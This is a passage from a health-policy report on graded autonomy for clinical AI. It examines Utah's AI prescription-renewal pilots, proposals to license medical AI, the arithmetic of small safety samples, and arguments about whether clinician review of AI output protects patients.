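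The objection also applies to single patients. Dinc and Ardic imagine an agent that monitors the blood tests of people on warfarin, a blood thinner that can cause dangerous bleeding if the dose is too high. Critical results trigger an immediate notification, borderline ones wait for a scheduled review, and the dose never changes without human consent. This works if somebody reads the notification in time. If a critical result arrives on Friday evening and nobody reads the message until Monday, the patient has taken three more doses that the result gave good reason to withhold.

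One reply is to connect patients with clinicians faster. Zafar Chaudry, the chief digital officer at Seattle Children's, told Wicklund that the hospital can put a patient in touch with a clinician within 70 seconds and solve the problem 90% of the time without AI, for less than it would cost to build an AI tool. These are an executive's figures for one hospital, and a rural clinic with a single doctor could not do the same.

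The better reply is that delay can justify overriding a default. In the formula above, harm from waiting raises *W*. If wrongly granting autonomy was nine times as harmful as wrongly withholding it, and delay triples the harm of withholding it, the certainty the hospital needs before granting autonomy falls from 90% to 75%. An implanted defibrillator, which shocks a failing heart without asking anyone, is the extreme case. For the warfarin patient, the hospital could make one narrow exception and let the agent tell the patient to skip tonight's dose when the result passes a fixed threshold, while the agent keeps trying to reach a doctor. A clinician would still have to approve any other change to the dose.

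This reply does not work where there is no clinician to wait for, because the patient has no doctor who could contribute knowledge or answer for the decision. A recommendation that nobody will read leaves the patient untreated, so the choice there is between an AI that acts and no care.

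## The case for letting clinical AI earn more autonomy

Many people who accept a low starting tier for clinical AI favor earned autonomy, in which a hospital or regulator moves a system up a tier, one function at a time, once it has met stated evidence requirements. For example, software might be allowed to renew a blood-pressure prescription while a doctor still decides whether to start one.

PHTI suggests basing AI autonomy on the training of residents, doctors who have finished medical school and get more independence as they show they can handle it. The comparison is imperfect because a resident who manages heart failure well can probably also manage a simple infection, whereas an AI model's skill at one task is weaker evidence of its skill at another. That is a good reason to grant more autonomy to individual functions rather than whole systems.

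### Compared with what?

The case for giving clinical AI more autonomy depends heavily on what it is compared with. In November 2025, PHTI brought together leaders from health systems, insurers, technology companies, investment firms and federal agencies. They felt strongly that AI should be compared with the care patients actually receive where they live, rather than with care that follows the guidelines, because only about half of patients get such care.

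High blood pressure shows how much the choice of comparison matters. About 120 million US adults have it, and only one in four has it under control, although effective drugs are generally cheap. An autonomous tool that got 40% of its patients under control would fall well short of what the guidelines call for but would still improve on current care. In the formula from the previous section, poor existing care raises *W*, the benefit lost by holding back a safe system.

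Workshop participants also wanted evidence requirements to rise with risk. For a tool that only assists, a developer might check past cases to see whether the advice was appropriate. A tool that starts treatment by itself might need prospective monitoring, which follows patients from the start, and an explicit safety floor, such as a limit on adverse events. The floor could become stricter if more patients were harmed.

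One idea from the workshop would reduce repeat testing. A regulator would define a principle such as "safe medication adjustment", and a company would validate its dosing method against it once. Later products using the same method would only have to show that they conformed. This seems workable for a fixed dosing protocol, where an engineer can check that the rules have not changed. It seems harder to apply to a language model, because a new version may reason differently about the same patient.

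Participants disagreed about how much evidence to require. Running a randomized trial for every version of a model may be impractical, but some people outside the workshop still call for trial-level evidence in every case. Participants also disagreed about whether to begin with low-risk patients, who are safer to practice on, or high-risk patients, who have more to gain. They did not settle how closely clinicians should oversee a model's clinical reasoning.

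Judging an AI against local care means, uncomfortably, that the worse a clinic's care is, the lower the standard its AI must meet. Participants expected academic hospitals to ask for local validation and poorer systems to accept less. One participant defended this, arguing that unrealistic standards deny care to the people who need it most. That is a fair point about benefit but much less convincing about harm, since a dangerous dose is as dangerous in a rural clinic as in a teaching hospital. Setting the same minimum safety standard everywhere, and comparing only benefit with local care, would address most of the objection.

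### Licensing software as a clinician

The FDA has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools as medical devices, mostly for narrow tasks such as reading one kind of scan. But a generative model can interpret a blood test, suggest a dose and counsel the patient. *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar and colleagues, 2025) argues that licensing, which already governs human clinicians, suits such models better than device rules.

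The proposal to license clinical AI is modeled on the oversight of advanced practitioners such as nurse practitioners, who need more supervision for some tasks than for others. Penn LDI, a health-policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, describes remedies for a licensed AI that performs badly. These would include a software patch or new guardrails, then suspension or revocation of the license. A public database would list disciplined models.

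The JAMA article on licensing that Hodges summarizes, by Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel, is more specific about who would do the testing. Under their proposal, Congress would create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight within the federal health department, funded by developers' fees. Specialty boards and the bodies that accredit hospitals and residency programs would help set the benchmarks.

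Bergman explained the steps to Penn LDI with the example of a rural clinic that has lost most of its doctors. The AI would first have to match or beat the median recent human score on all three parts of the US medical licensing exam, and on any relevant specialty exam. Next it would work in the clinic under supervision, with clinicians reviewing a set number of its cases. It would get a license only after both steps, and only for a defined scope in that setting. It might take histories and recommend next steps but not prescribe without a clinician, so prescribing would remain at Observe-and-Suggest.

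The license would last a year or two and lapse unless the office renewed it, so nobody would have to prove harm to end it. This seems better than relying on revocation alone, because regulators can be slow to take away something a clinic has come to depend on.

The two groups differ over exams. In *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, Bressman (2026) writes that a board-style exam is no longer a meaningful test, since a model can do well on it and still produce made-up facts, answers that please users, or different answers to the same question on different days. Bressman wants a central authority to measure those faults before deployment. If Bressman is right, the exam in Bergman's scheme filters out very little, and the scheme depends almost entirely on how many supervised cases the AI must handle and who reviews them.

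Support for licensing is growing among academic physicians and policy experts, according to HealthExec's *Call gets louder to license medical GenAI like any human healthcare professional*. Patel and Blumenthal proposed licensing in JAMA Health Forum in 2026. The American Legislative Exchange Council, which drafts model bills for state legislators, has its own licensing proposal, the *Clinical AI Services Act*. The model bill would set up a state Advisory Board of Autonomous Clinical Practice. It would exempt software that only advises a licensed provider, as long as the provider keeps authority over both the decision and its execution. Software would therefore need a license at almost exactly the point where it goes beyond Observe-and-Suggest.

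In an editorial responding to Bressman's group, Rittenberg (2025) accepts that generative models can make humanlike errors, such as lapses of judgment, but finds that the proposal leaves critical details unresolved. One obvious difficulty is what the license would cover. A doctor's license covers one person for decades, whereas a developer may replace a model several times a year. Letting the license carry over to each new version would mean approving software that nobody had examined, while a license that expired with every update would be nearly useless.

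Bergman replies to doubters that only AI working with little or no supervision can make up a shortfall of tens of thousands of physicians. AI that helps existing clinicians work faster can only stretch the current supply, and pushing more patients through may worsen burnout.

### What Utah waived

Utah is trying earned autonomy on real patients without waiting for a national license. In 2024 its legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy that can agree to suspend particular state rules for a company for a limited time. The agency that regulates the industry must also join the agreement, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

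In October 2025, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the state's licensing division signed an agreement with Doctronic, a company that runs an AI health assistant. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which kept "draft" in its title after the signing, lets Doctronic's AI authorize prescription renewals for Utah residents. The division promised not to enforce the rules against unlicensed practice for that purpose, and not to pursue a clinician whose only part in a renewal was to be the named prescriber. A renewal could therefore reach the pharmacy under the name of a doctor who had not seen it. Federal law still applied, and patients could still sue.

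The service went live in January 2026. A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software checks Surescripts, a national network of pharmacy records, for a more recent prescription. It then asks about the condition, side effects, other drugs, allergies and recent illness, and either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It is not allowed to start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The agreed list has about 190 drugs.

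Physician review recedes in three phases:

- For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
- For the next 1,000 patients, the renewal goes out first, and physicians review every one afterwards.
- After that, physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month, with a quarterly analysis of the cases that the AI escalated.

In this report's terms, the pilot skipped Observe-and-Suggest, began at Act-with-Confirmation, and moves to Act-Autonomously at patient 251 if the state agrees that phase one went well. In phase one, the software prepares a renewal and a doctor releases it. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle says in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that "the AI is still doing all the work". The same article reports that phase two will review a 10% sample, which is much weaker than the full review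 in the signed agreement.

The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure in each phase, including how often physicians agree with the AI and how often pharmacists ask for a human, but it sets no passing threshold for any measure. Doctronic reports monthly, and either the company or the office can end the agreement at any time. The agreement runs for twelve months from signing and can be extended once, by up to another year.

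As part of its evidence, Doctronic's proposal cited a study of 500 urgent-care visits in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases and its top diagnosis matched in 81%. Both of Doctronic's founders co-wrote the study. Choosing a treatment for a new complaint is a different task from judging whether an old prescription is still right, so under a function-by-function policy this study should count for little.

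### The licensing board objects

Utah's medical licensing board learned of the agreement only after the service had started. Its letter to the state (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026) is dated April 20, 2026 and has 11 signatures. The Associated Press story *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (ABC News, 2026) mistakenly dates the letter to March, perhaps because the head of the AI office had discussed the pilot at the board's March meeting.

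The board asked the state to suspend the program immediately, pending further discussion. It argued that a refill is a clinical decision, in which someone reconsiders the dose, looks for side effects and new interactions, and checks that the drug still works. Patients who keep refilling without this review may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

The state refused the next day. Officials wrote in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch, that physicians were still approving every renewal, and that the board's role was advisory. They offered to share data on how often physicians agreed with the AI, and complained that the board had reached its position outside a public meeting.

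Physician approval meant that patients were fairly well protected in April, but this answers only part of the objection. The board was worried about renewals without a doctor's assessment, which the pilot is supposed to reach in phase three, and full review in phase one is no evidence that those renewals will be safe.

The state gave a fuller answer two weeks later in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), which relies on the same comparison as PHTI's workshop. Critics wanted Doctronic to read each patient's full medical record. The office replied that ordinary renewals often happen without the full record. Doctors covering for colleagues work through queues of refill requests with limited review, telehealth companies renew drugs for patients they have never met, and a Utah pharmacist can give an emergency refill based on the pharmacy's own file.

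The office also explained the weakness of this defense. An emergency doctor can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may know them. A missing record matters most in long-term illness, which is what the pilot treats, because the right dose depends on how the patient's kidneys, blood pressure or mood have changed. The office offered the reassurance that the drug list leaves out medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. This is not quite right, because the list attached to the agreement includes metformin, a diabetes drug for which kidney tests are relevant, according to the memorandum itself.

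In the end the office recommended a compromise. Doctronic would urge patients to connect their medical record or take a free video visit, but patients could decline both if they gave a reason. A strict requirement would have shut out many people without a regular doctor, who make up 22.1% of Utah adults by one estimate.

The memorandum also tightened the pilot. The office wanted Doctronic to drop flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, and to ask patients on certain blood thinners about bleeding, new painkillers and planned procedures, with any "yes" going to a physician. It also wanted Doctronic to remove a clause from its terms of service claiming that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the licensing board, confirms that one drug came off the list. The board failed to get the pilot suspended, but criticism from doctors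 and pharmacists did change what the software may do.

### What the first results show

About three months in, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. When its physicians and its AI disagreed, Doctronic rated the risk from none to minor-to-moderate. An outside team that deliberately attacked the system found possible weaknesses. The office did not yet have robust evidence that patients benefited.

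Results for the first five months followed in May, and Fierce Healthcare reported them in August, when the pilot was still in phase one. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician reviewer agreed with 91% of these recommendations. When the first reviewer wanted more information, a second physician looked at the case, and at least one of the two approved in 97% of cases. Physicians thought 31% of the cases that the AI escalated for clinical reasons did not need escalation.

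These figures are encouraging about the AI's caution, but they are weaker evidence of safety than they seem. Doctronic's own physicians did the reviewing. Only the disagreements got a second opinion, so the second review could raise the approval rate but not lower it. A fair review would also have sent a sample of the agreements to a second physician. The reviewers knew what the AI had recommended, which may have swayed them.

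The biggest problem is that reviewers judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If that information didn't show that a patient's kidneys were getting worse, the reviewer would not know. The AI and the reviewer would both approve the renewal, and the case would count as agreement.

### The October 2026 pilots

In October Utah went further and let an AI write initial prescriptions. Nolla Health's app treats adults with mild to moderate acne, using only creams and gels. It chooses from preapproved treatments based on photographs and structured questions, and costs from $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

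ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a pilot that reduces physician oversight in stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the AI prescribes by itself and a physician reviews its work daily. After that, physicians check a weekly sample until the pilot ends on October 5, 2027. Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in real cases.

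Nolla's approval stage covers fewer than half as many patients as Doctronic's, even though Nolla writes first prescriptions, which sound like a bigger step than Doctronic's renewals. This is defensible because the wrong acne cream usually causes a rash, while a wrongly renewed blood thinner can cause a fatal bleed. If evidence should rise with risk, Doctronic's riskier drugs need longer testing, but the agreement gives all of Doctronic's drugs the same three phases.

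The state approved two other pilots around the same time, but neither had begun by October 8. August AI will authorize routine refills, and Expect Fitness will design pelvic-floor exercise plans for women. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) also lists a pilot with Legion Health and reports that Intermountain and University of Utah Health have signed on.

The state has also changed how it runs the experiment. It set up a joint working group with the licensing board after the April dispute, asked the board to help assess about 40 new proposals, and involved it before Nolla's launch. Stevens (2026) reports in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* that outside evaluators came in with the October pilots. Independent evaluation is probably the most valuable of these changes, since the published results so far come from the company that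 could benefit from them.

### How little a clean record proves

If phase one ends with no serious harm among 250 patients, that is only weak evidence that the system is safe.

Let *p* be the true chance that a case ends in serious harm. If cases are independent, the chance of seeing no harm in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the value of *p* at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

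(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms and using ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p* for small *p* gives *np* ≈ 3, so the bound is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Cases without serious harm | Example | Upper 95% bound | Harms per 100,000 cases at that bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Nolla, first stage | 3% | 3,000 |
| 250 | Doctronic, phase one | 1.2% | 1,200 |
| 600 | Nolla, first two stages | 0.5% | 500 |
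| 1,250 | Doctronic, phases one and two | 0.24% | 240 |
| 3,000 | | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | | 0.01% | 10 |

The true rate may be far lower than this bound, which is an upper limit rather than an estimate. But 250 cases without serious harm are too few to distinguish a very safe system from one that seriously harms one patient in 1,000, because the second system would have a 78% chance of producing the same result.

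Even these bounds are optimistic, because they hold only if someone notices every harm. If reviewers detect only half of the harms, the bound doubles. A patient who bleeds three weeks after a renewal may go to a hospital that doesn't know about Doctronic, so the reviewers may never learn of the bleed.

The same arithmetic applies to doctors. Nobody seems to know how often a hurried refill by a covering physician causes serious harm, and the Utah office found little national data on how carefully physicians review refills. Requiring proof that AI's rate of serious harm is below one in 10,000 may hold it to a standard that human refills have never met. Showing that the AI is as safe as current practice requires measuring current practice too.

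### What a promotion rule needs

A sound rule would start with a shadow period, in which the system makes a decision for each patient but nobody sees or acts on it at the time. Clinicians decide independently, and an evaluator compares the two decisions afterwards. The clinicians should have the full medical record, or they will miss the same things the AI does. Utah's phase one is not a shadow period, because the physician sees the AI's answer before judging it.

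The hospital or regulator should set the threshold before the data come in. It has to specify which errors count, how serious they are and how many are too many. Without a threshold, the company can reasonably call 91% agreement a success while the board reasonably calls it a failure.

The sample size should depend on the harm the rule is meant to exclude. For acne cream, a few hundred cases may be enough. For blood thinners, ruling out a rate of one serious harm in 1,000 takes about 3,000 cases with complete follow-up and no serious harm. If one such harm occurs, the requirement rises to roughly 4,700 cases. An evaluator can learn faster by counting more common errors that lead to harm, such as missed interactions, or by testing the system on thousands of invented patients with a hidden reason not to renew their prescription. These tests cost little, but they only cover dangers that somebody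 has thought of.

Auditing has to continue after promotion, and a small random sample is not enough. If Doctronic renews 10,000 prescriptions a month in phase three and ten of them are dangerous, a 5% sample has only about a 40% chance of including any of the ten. Auditors would do better to add renewals involving the riskiest drugs or the oldest patients to the random sample, and to look for hospital admissions after renewals.

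Finally, the rule should name in advance the events that return a function to a lower tier, such as one serious preventable harm or a rise in disagreements above a fixed level. Utah can modify or cancel its pilot at any time, and the removal of flecainide shows that it will act on a single drug. But without a trigger set beforehand, regulators have to negotiate every demotion with a company that could lose customers. A demotion also requires doctors who are free to take the work back, and a clinic that has cut staff because of the AI may not have them.

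A change to the software should be a reason to retest it. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since physicians had found it too cautious. That may well help patients, but the existing record would be that of the more cautious version, not the tuned one.

### Why critics remain unconvinced

Some objections would remain even with a good promotion rule. A pharmacist in Drug Topics (2026) points out that Doctronic, unlike a pharmacist, cannot measure the blood pressure of someone who wants more lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug. Handling more cases would not fix this, because the system would still lack the reading. Requiring a recent reading for renewal would solve the problem. The office has proposed a similar requirement for chlorthalidone, another blood-pressure drug, with a blood test around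 the time of the first refill.

Critics also doubt that companies and states will limit AI autonomy to what the evidence supports. In Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), Pavelle was already looking ahead to AI prescriptions for strep throat and urinary infections. Bressman, who supports licensing, sees a pattern in Utah of companies setting their own benchmarks, persuading regulators to accept them, and deploying first while promising to study performance later. Utah's outside evaluators partly address this concern, but the Doctronic agreement still has no pass mark.

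Another question is whether AI is the best fix for missed refills. Doctronic's own proposal cites an AMA article on how doctors can save two hours a day by writing prescriptions that last a year. Longer prescriptions need no waiver or new software, and a trial could compare them with AI renewals. But they would not help Utah adults who have no regular doctor to write one, and these are the patients for whom it is most realistic to compare AI renewals with no care at all.

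## The case against relying on a clinician's approval

Some critics doubt that having clinicians check an AI's output does much to protect patients. Both the Observe-and-Suggest default and earned autonomy rely on these checks. Under the default, a clinician judges every suggestion. With earned autonomy, clinicians check a system's early decisions, as Doctronic's physicians do in Utah, and their agreement becomes evidence for letting the system act alone.

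Some of these critics would let AI act alone on tasks it does better than doctors, and have the two share the rest. Others would keep people in charge, but object that suggestion-only tools make clinicians take the blame for errors they had no realistic chance of detecting.

### Why approval may fail

*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes an endocrinologist who scans a patient's thyroid and sees a harmless cyst. An AI tool flags the same cyst as highly suspicious for cancer. If the doctor defers to the tool, the patient may have a biopsy they don't need. If the doctor overrides it, they have to document the reasons and reassure the patient, and they may be liable for a delayed diagnosis if the tool was right. The doctor knows that the tool disagrees but has learned nothing new about the patient that would help settle who is right.

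To stop an error, a reviewer has to be alert, have time to look, know enough to see that the output is wrong, and be willing to reject it. The critics think all four conditions often fail.

Alertness fades when a system is usually right. AHRQ, the US federal agency for healthcare quality research, calls this vigilance decrement. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* gives the example of a clinician who has approved 200 recommendations in a row without incident and reads the next one less carefully than the first. A more accurate model can therefore weaken the human check. In *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024) also consider vigilance too unreliable for hospitals to depend on as much as they do, though they would strengthen it through better design rather than abandon it.

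A doctor who approves an order in under five seconds is technically in the loop but provides little oversight. Abulibdeh (2026), in *Who's really in the loop?*, argues that time pressure, automation bias and institutional constraints reduce much of this review to "symbolic reassurance".

Knowledge may be the hardest condition to meet. A doctor can easily spot a penicillin recommendation for a patient with a penicillin allergy. But no amount of time and effort on a single case would reveal a bias between groups, like the one that kept Black patients from getting extra help with their care.

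### Dividing the work instead of sharing it

Many people in medicine expected a doctor with AI to outperform either one alone. Pranav Rajpurkar, who studies medical AI at Harvard, and the cardiologist Eric Topol warned in a February 2025 New York Times essay that this assumption "might prove to be incorrect" (excerpted in Guts and Growth's *The Future of Medicine*, 2025). They developed an alternative for radiology that July. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* quotes Rajpurkar saying that radiologists are "afraid to trust AI fully, but too reliant to ignore it".

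Their argument has three premises. The first is that radiologists do not know when to trust the AI over themselves, so they ignore good advice and follow bad advice. The second is that radiologists and the AI are better at different parts of the work. The third is that a hospital can tell beforehand which parts, or which patients, to assign to each. If all three hold, giving radiologists and the AI separate jobs should work better than having one check the other.

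Rajpurkar and Topol describe three ways to divide work between AI and radiologists. The AI can go first, gathering the relevant history from the patient's record before the radiologist interprets the scan. The radiologist can go first, with the AI then drafting the report and suggesting follow-up. Or the hospital can sort the cases, giving some to the AI alone, some to a radiologist alone, and the rest to both. Carey reports in *Informatics leaders propose AI model integration framework* that Rajpurkar and Topol favored sorting. For example, an AI might clear normal chest X-rays by itself and send only the abnormal ones to a radiologist.

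Only the sorting model clearly breaks with Observe-and-Suggest, because nobody reviews the X-rays that the AI clears. It also depends most on the third premise. If the AI mistakes a tumor for normal tissue, no radiologist reads the scan. Rajpurkar and Topol therefore want pilot programs and a certification process first, and they reject both complete automation and the current assistive approach. Rajpurkar said "We're not there yet" in 2025 when asked about AI that could cover the range of a senior resident's work.

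By August 2026, Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla had argued in the JAMA essay *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* that AI alone will probably beat both doctors and doctor-AI teams at the cognitive parts of medicine. They expect it to be ready for "some, maybe many" workflows by 2030. They also make a stronger claim than Rajpurkar and Topol: once AI is consistently better than doctors at a task, a doctor who steps in to correct it will usually make the results worse.

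Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) sets out two reasons not to rely on a clinician's approval. The first is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even after learning that the machine is more accurate. This tendency is strongest among highly trained experts. The second is deskilling. Doctors who leave a task to AI get less practice at it and may eventually lack the skill to notice when the AI is wrong.

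A short calculation shows how a competent reviewer can do harm. Let *e* be the share of cases the AI gets wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the doctor corrects, and *f* the share of the AI's correct answers that the doctor replaces with wrong ones. Review improves accuracy only if:

*ec* > (1 − *e*)*f*

Suppose a doctor corrects half of the AI's errors and wrongly changes 2% of its correct answers. If the AI is wrong in 10% of cases, then among 1,000 patients the doctor removes 50 errors and adds 18. If the AI is wrong in only 1% of cases, the same doctor removes 5 errors and adds about 20. The review would then be worth keeping only if the errors it removed were, on average, at least four times as harmful as those it added.

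The critics focus on different terms in the formula. Emanuel and colleagues worry mostly about *f*, the good advice that doctors reject, while the critics who want people to stay in charge worry mostly about *c*, the bad advice that doctors approve. Few hospitals are likely to know either number for the tools they use.

The JAMA essay is weakest on its first premise, that AI is already consistently better. Most of the evidence for this comes from written cases and simulated patients. Sumant Ranji, a physician, points out in a reply in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* that doing better at measurable steps, such as choosing tests, does not always make patients healthier. Two of the essay's four writers also have money at stake. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI clinic company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and OpenAI.

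According to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), the essay also makes an exception for radiology because AI alone has not reliably beaten doctors there. This complicates the division-of-labor argument as a whole, since Rajpurkar and Topol wanted to begin with radiology.

Accepting that doctors are poor monitors does not require removing them. Robert Wachter helped write the 2024 article on the limits of vigilance, but in a later book he predicts that the best care will come from doctors aided by AI and calls AI-only care medicine's "economy class". His position makes sense if doctors contribute something besides catching errors, such as finding out what the patient wants.

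### The moral crumple zone

The critics who want to keep people in charge also worry about who gets blamed when something goes wrong. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) gave this problem its best-known name, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person with little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the technology.

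One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's airspeed sensors, and the autopilot, which needed their readings, disconnected, leaving the pilots in control. One of them pulled the nose up, although recovering from a stall requires pushing it down. The angle became so steep that the computer treated the reading as invalid, and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right action, the reading became valid again and the warning came back. All 228 people on board died. American news coverage focused on the pilots' confusion, though Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them on other planes.

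Elish blames part of this on how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. The autopilot on Flight 447 had not failed by that standard, so only the pilots were left to blame. Observe-and-Suggest could have a similar effect in medicine. If a tool's instructions say that a clinician reviews every output, then any bad advice that reaches a patient looks like the clinician's failure to review it properly.

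Operators are not always blamed. In the 1980s, a software error caused the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, to give several patients massive overdoses, and the manufacturer was blamed. The technicians could have learned of the malfunction only from patients who felt pain. Elish contrasts them with the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, who knew that something was wrong but lacked the information to fix it. Newspapers blamed that accident on human error.

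A doctor who approves bad advice is more like the plant operators, because the log shows that the doctor had a chance to stop it. However, Elish studied a few famous accidents, so the article shows how a moral crumple zone can form but not how often this happens. It is also about public blame, not legal liability.

### The liability sink

*Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (Lawton, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) makes a legal version of the argument for England and Wales. Suppose a tool recommends insulin for a patient with diabetes, and the doctor cannot see how it reached that answer. The doctor can accept the recommendation or make their own decision. National Health Service guidance says a healthcare professional must make the final decision and may be legally accountable for it.

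A patient who is harmed will probably find it easier to sue the doctor than the developer. To sue the developer, the patient must prove a defect in software that even experts struggle to interpret. The claim would also fall under a British product law from 1987 that does not seem to cover software sold without hardware. The doctor therefore takes on liability that others should share. The hospital usually pays the damages, but only after a finding that its doctor was at fault.

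Lawton and colleagues also point out that developers can get a product to market faster and more cheaply by presenting it as clinical support rather than a diagnostic tool. The advisory label can therefore save a company money while leaving most of the legal risk with the doctor. This is a reason to be suspicious when a vendor praises human oversight, but it doesn't mean the advisory tier is wrong.

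The liability-sink argument is a prediction about how courts would treat AI cases and does not rest on a series of past judgments. Its first writer, Tom Lawton, who heads clinical AI at a hospital trust in Bradford, also declared a competing interest as "a potential liability sink".

### Information without recommendations

The same research group then tested how clinicians react to different kinds of advice. *Avoiding the AI ‘Off-Switch’* (Lawton, Porter and Habli, 2025) reports the results. The MPS Foundation, which is connected to an organization that defends clinicians against legal claims, funded the study. In mock consultations with actors playing patients, diabetes doctors decided whether to start insulin, and obstetric doctors decided whether to advise a caesarean section.

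The researchers faked the AI to control its output. They compared six arrangements, from no AI at all to an AI that had already talked with the patient. Each clinician worked through three scenarios with three of the six arrangements. Most clinicians preferred a version that displayed relevant facts, such as the risk of uterine rupture, and made no recommendation. Disagreeing with the AI bothered them more than surveys had suggested. One obstetric doctor said, "It made me second guess myself quite a lot."

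The white paper recommends that AI tools give clinicians information but no recommendations until the UK reforms its product liability law. A doctor who rejects a recommendation and turns out to be wrong will have to explain the rejection, perhaps in court. Showing the doctor only a risk figure avoids this because there is no recommendation to reject.

This is stricter than Observe-and-Suggest, because it would permit Liu and Liu's A0 (inform) but not A1 (advise). Emanuel and colleagues have the opposite objection, that the default allows too little.

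The study used actors and could not measure health outcomes, so it is better evidence of what clinicians like than of what keeps patients safe. Information can also act as a recommendation. A screen that shows a high risk for vaginal birth and a low one for a caesarean more or less amounts to a recommendation for the caesarean. The white paper attributes one of the unhappiest reactions to the version without recommendations. A doctor felt guilty for disagreeing with that version but still thought it was wrong.

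### When rules require a human

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green extended the argument from individual tools to the rules that govern them. He surveyed 41 policies and found two flaws. People cannot reliably provide the oversight the policies require. By relying on that oversight anyway, the policies let agencies adopt faulty algorithms with a false sense of security and shift blame from agencies and developers to frontline staff.

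Green would replace this with institutional oversight. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its staff can oversee the algorithm as proposed. The public would then review the justification and evidence before the agency used the algorithm.

Green's demand for evidence applies well to hospitals, although Green was not writing about them and a public review of every sepsis alert would be excessive. The default places the burden of proof on anyone who wants a system to do more than advise. Green would also require evidence from a hospital that says a clinician's review makes its advisory tool safe. The hospital could provide it by adding known errors to test cases and counting how many its clinicians catch.

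In Europe, the AI Act will make human oversight of high-risk systems a legal duty. *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide, advises healthcare facilities to give overseers the authority and technical means to switch a system off, and to design oversight to counter automation bias. Green's objection would still apply to a hospital that adopted these measures as policy without checking whether they worked.

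### How defenders of the default reply

Few defenders claim that a hurried approval protects anyone. They reply that hospitals have set up review badly and can improve it. Duke Health's *Comment* describes a proposal with four conditions for meaningful oversight: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it, and a practical ability to intervene.

Better interfaces can help clinicians know enough to judge the AI's suggestions. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* recommends that reviewers of high-stakes orders see the AI's reasoning as well as the action it proposes. A hospital could also have doctors record their own view before they see the AI's, so they can compare the two. These measures should catch more of the errors that show up in a single patient's case, such as a missed allergy, but they would do little about biases between groups of patients.

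Protected review time is the most direct answer to rubber-stamping, but it takes a lot of time. A doctor who receives 60 suggestions a day and spends two minutes on each needs two hours to review them. A hospital that cannot spare the time could cut the number of suggestions, or keep careful review for the risky ones and let the system handle trivial ones alone. Choosing the second option would mean accepting part of the division-of-labor argument.

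Shared liability answers the complaint about blame. Stanford Medicine (2025) describes a report from a JAMA summit that calls for developers, clinicians, regulators and patients to share responsibility throughout a tool's life. Lawton and colleagues discuss a proposal for insurance that would pool the risk between clinicians and software companies. They want clinicians to carry part of the burden rather than all of it. Sharing liability would also give developers a stronger reason to fix their products. It might make a tired doctor more willing to override bad advice, though it would not make that doctor more observant.

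Patients' preference for a doctor does not show that the doctor would notice if an LLM were wrong. AMA chief executive John Whyte defended the clinician's role by asking Axios whether anyone with chest pain would really want to go to the emergency room "and be treated by an LLM". Many people would not, and that is a good reason to offer them a doctor.

### Four questions that divide the positions

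Much of the disagreement is about four questions. The first two are separate questions because a doctor who catches half of an AI's errors can still make the results worse, as the calculation above shows. The table gives the answers that supporters of each position expect.

| Question | Defenders of the default | Supporters of earned autonomy | Critics of approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do clinicians catch the AI's errors? | Yes, often enough to matter, if they have time and a good interface | Well enough to supervise a system while it proves itself | Not reliably, and least of all when the AI is usually right |
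| Does a clinician with AI beat AI alone? | Yes, because the clinician knows things about the patient that the AI does not | It depends on the function, and for some routine ones the clinician adds little | Emanuel and colleagues: no, once AI is consistently better. Lawton and colleagues: it can, if the AI informs and the clinician decides |
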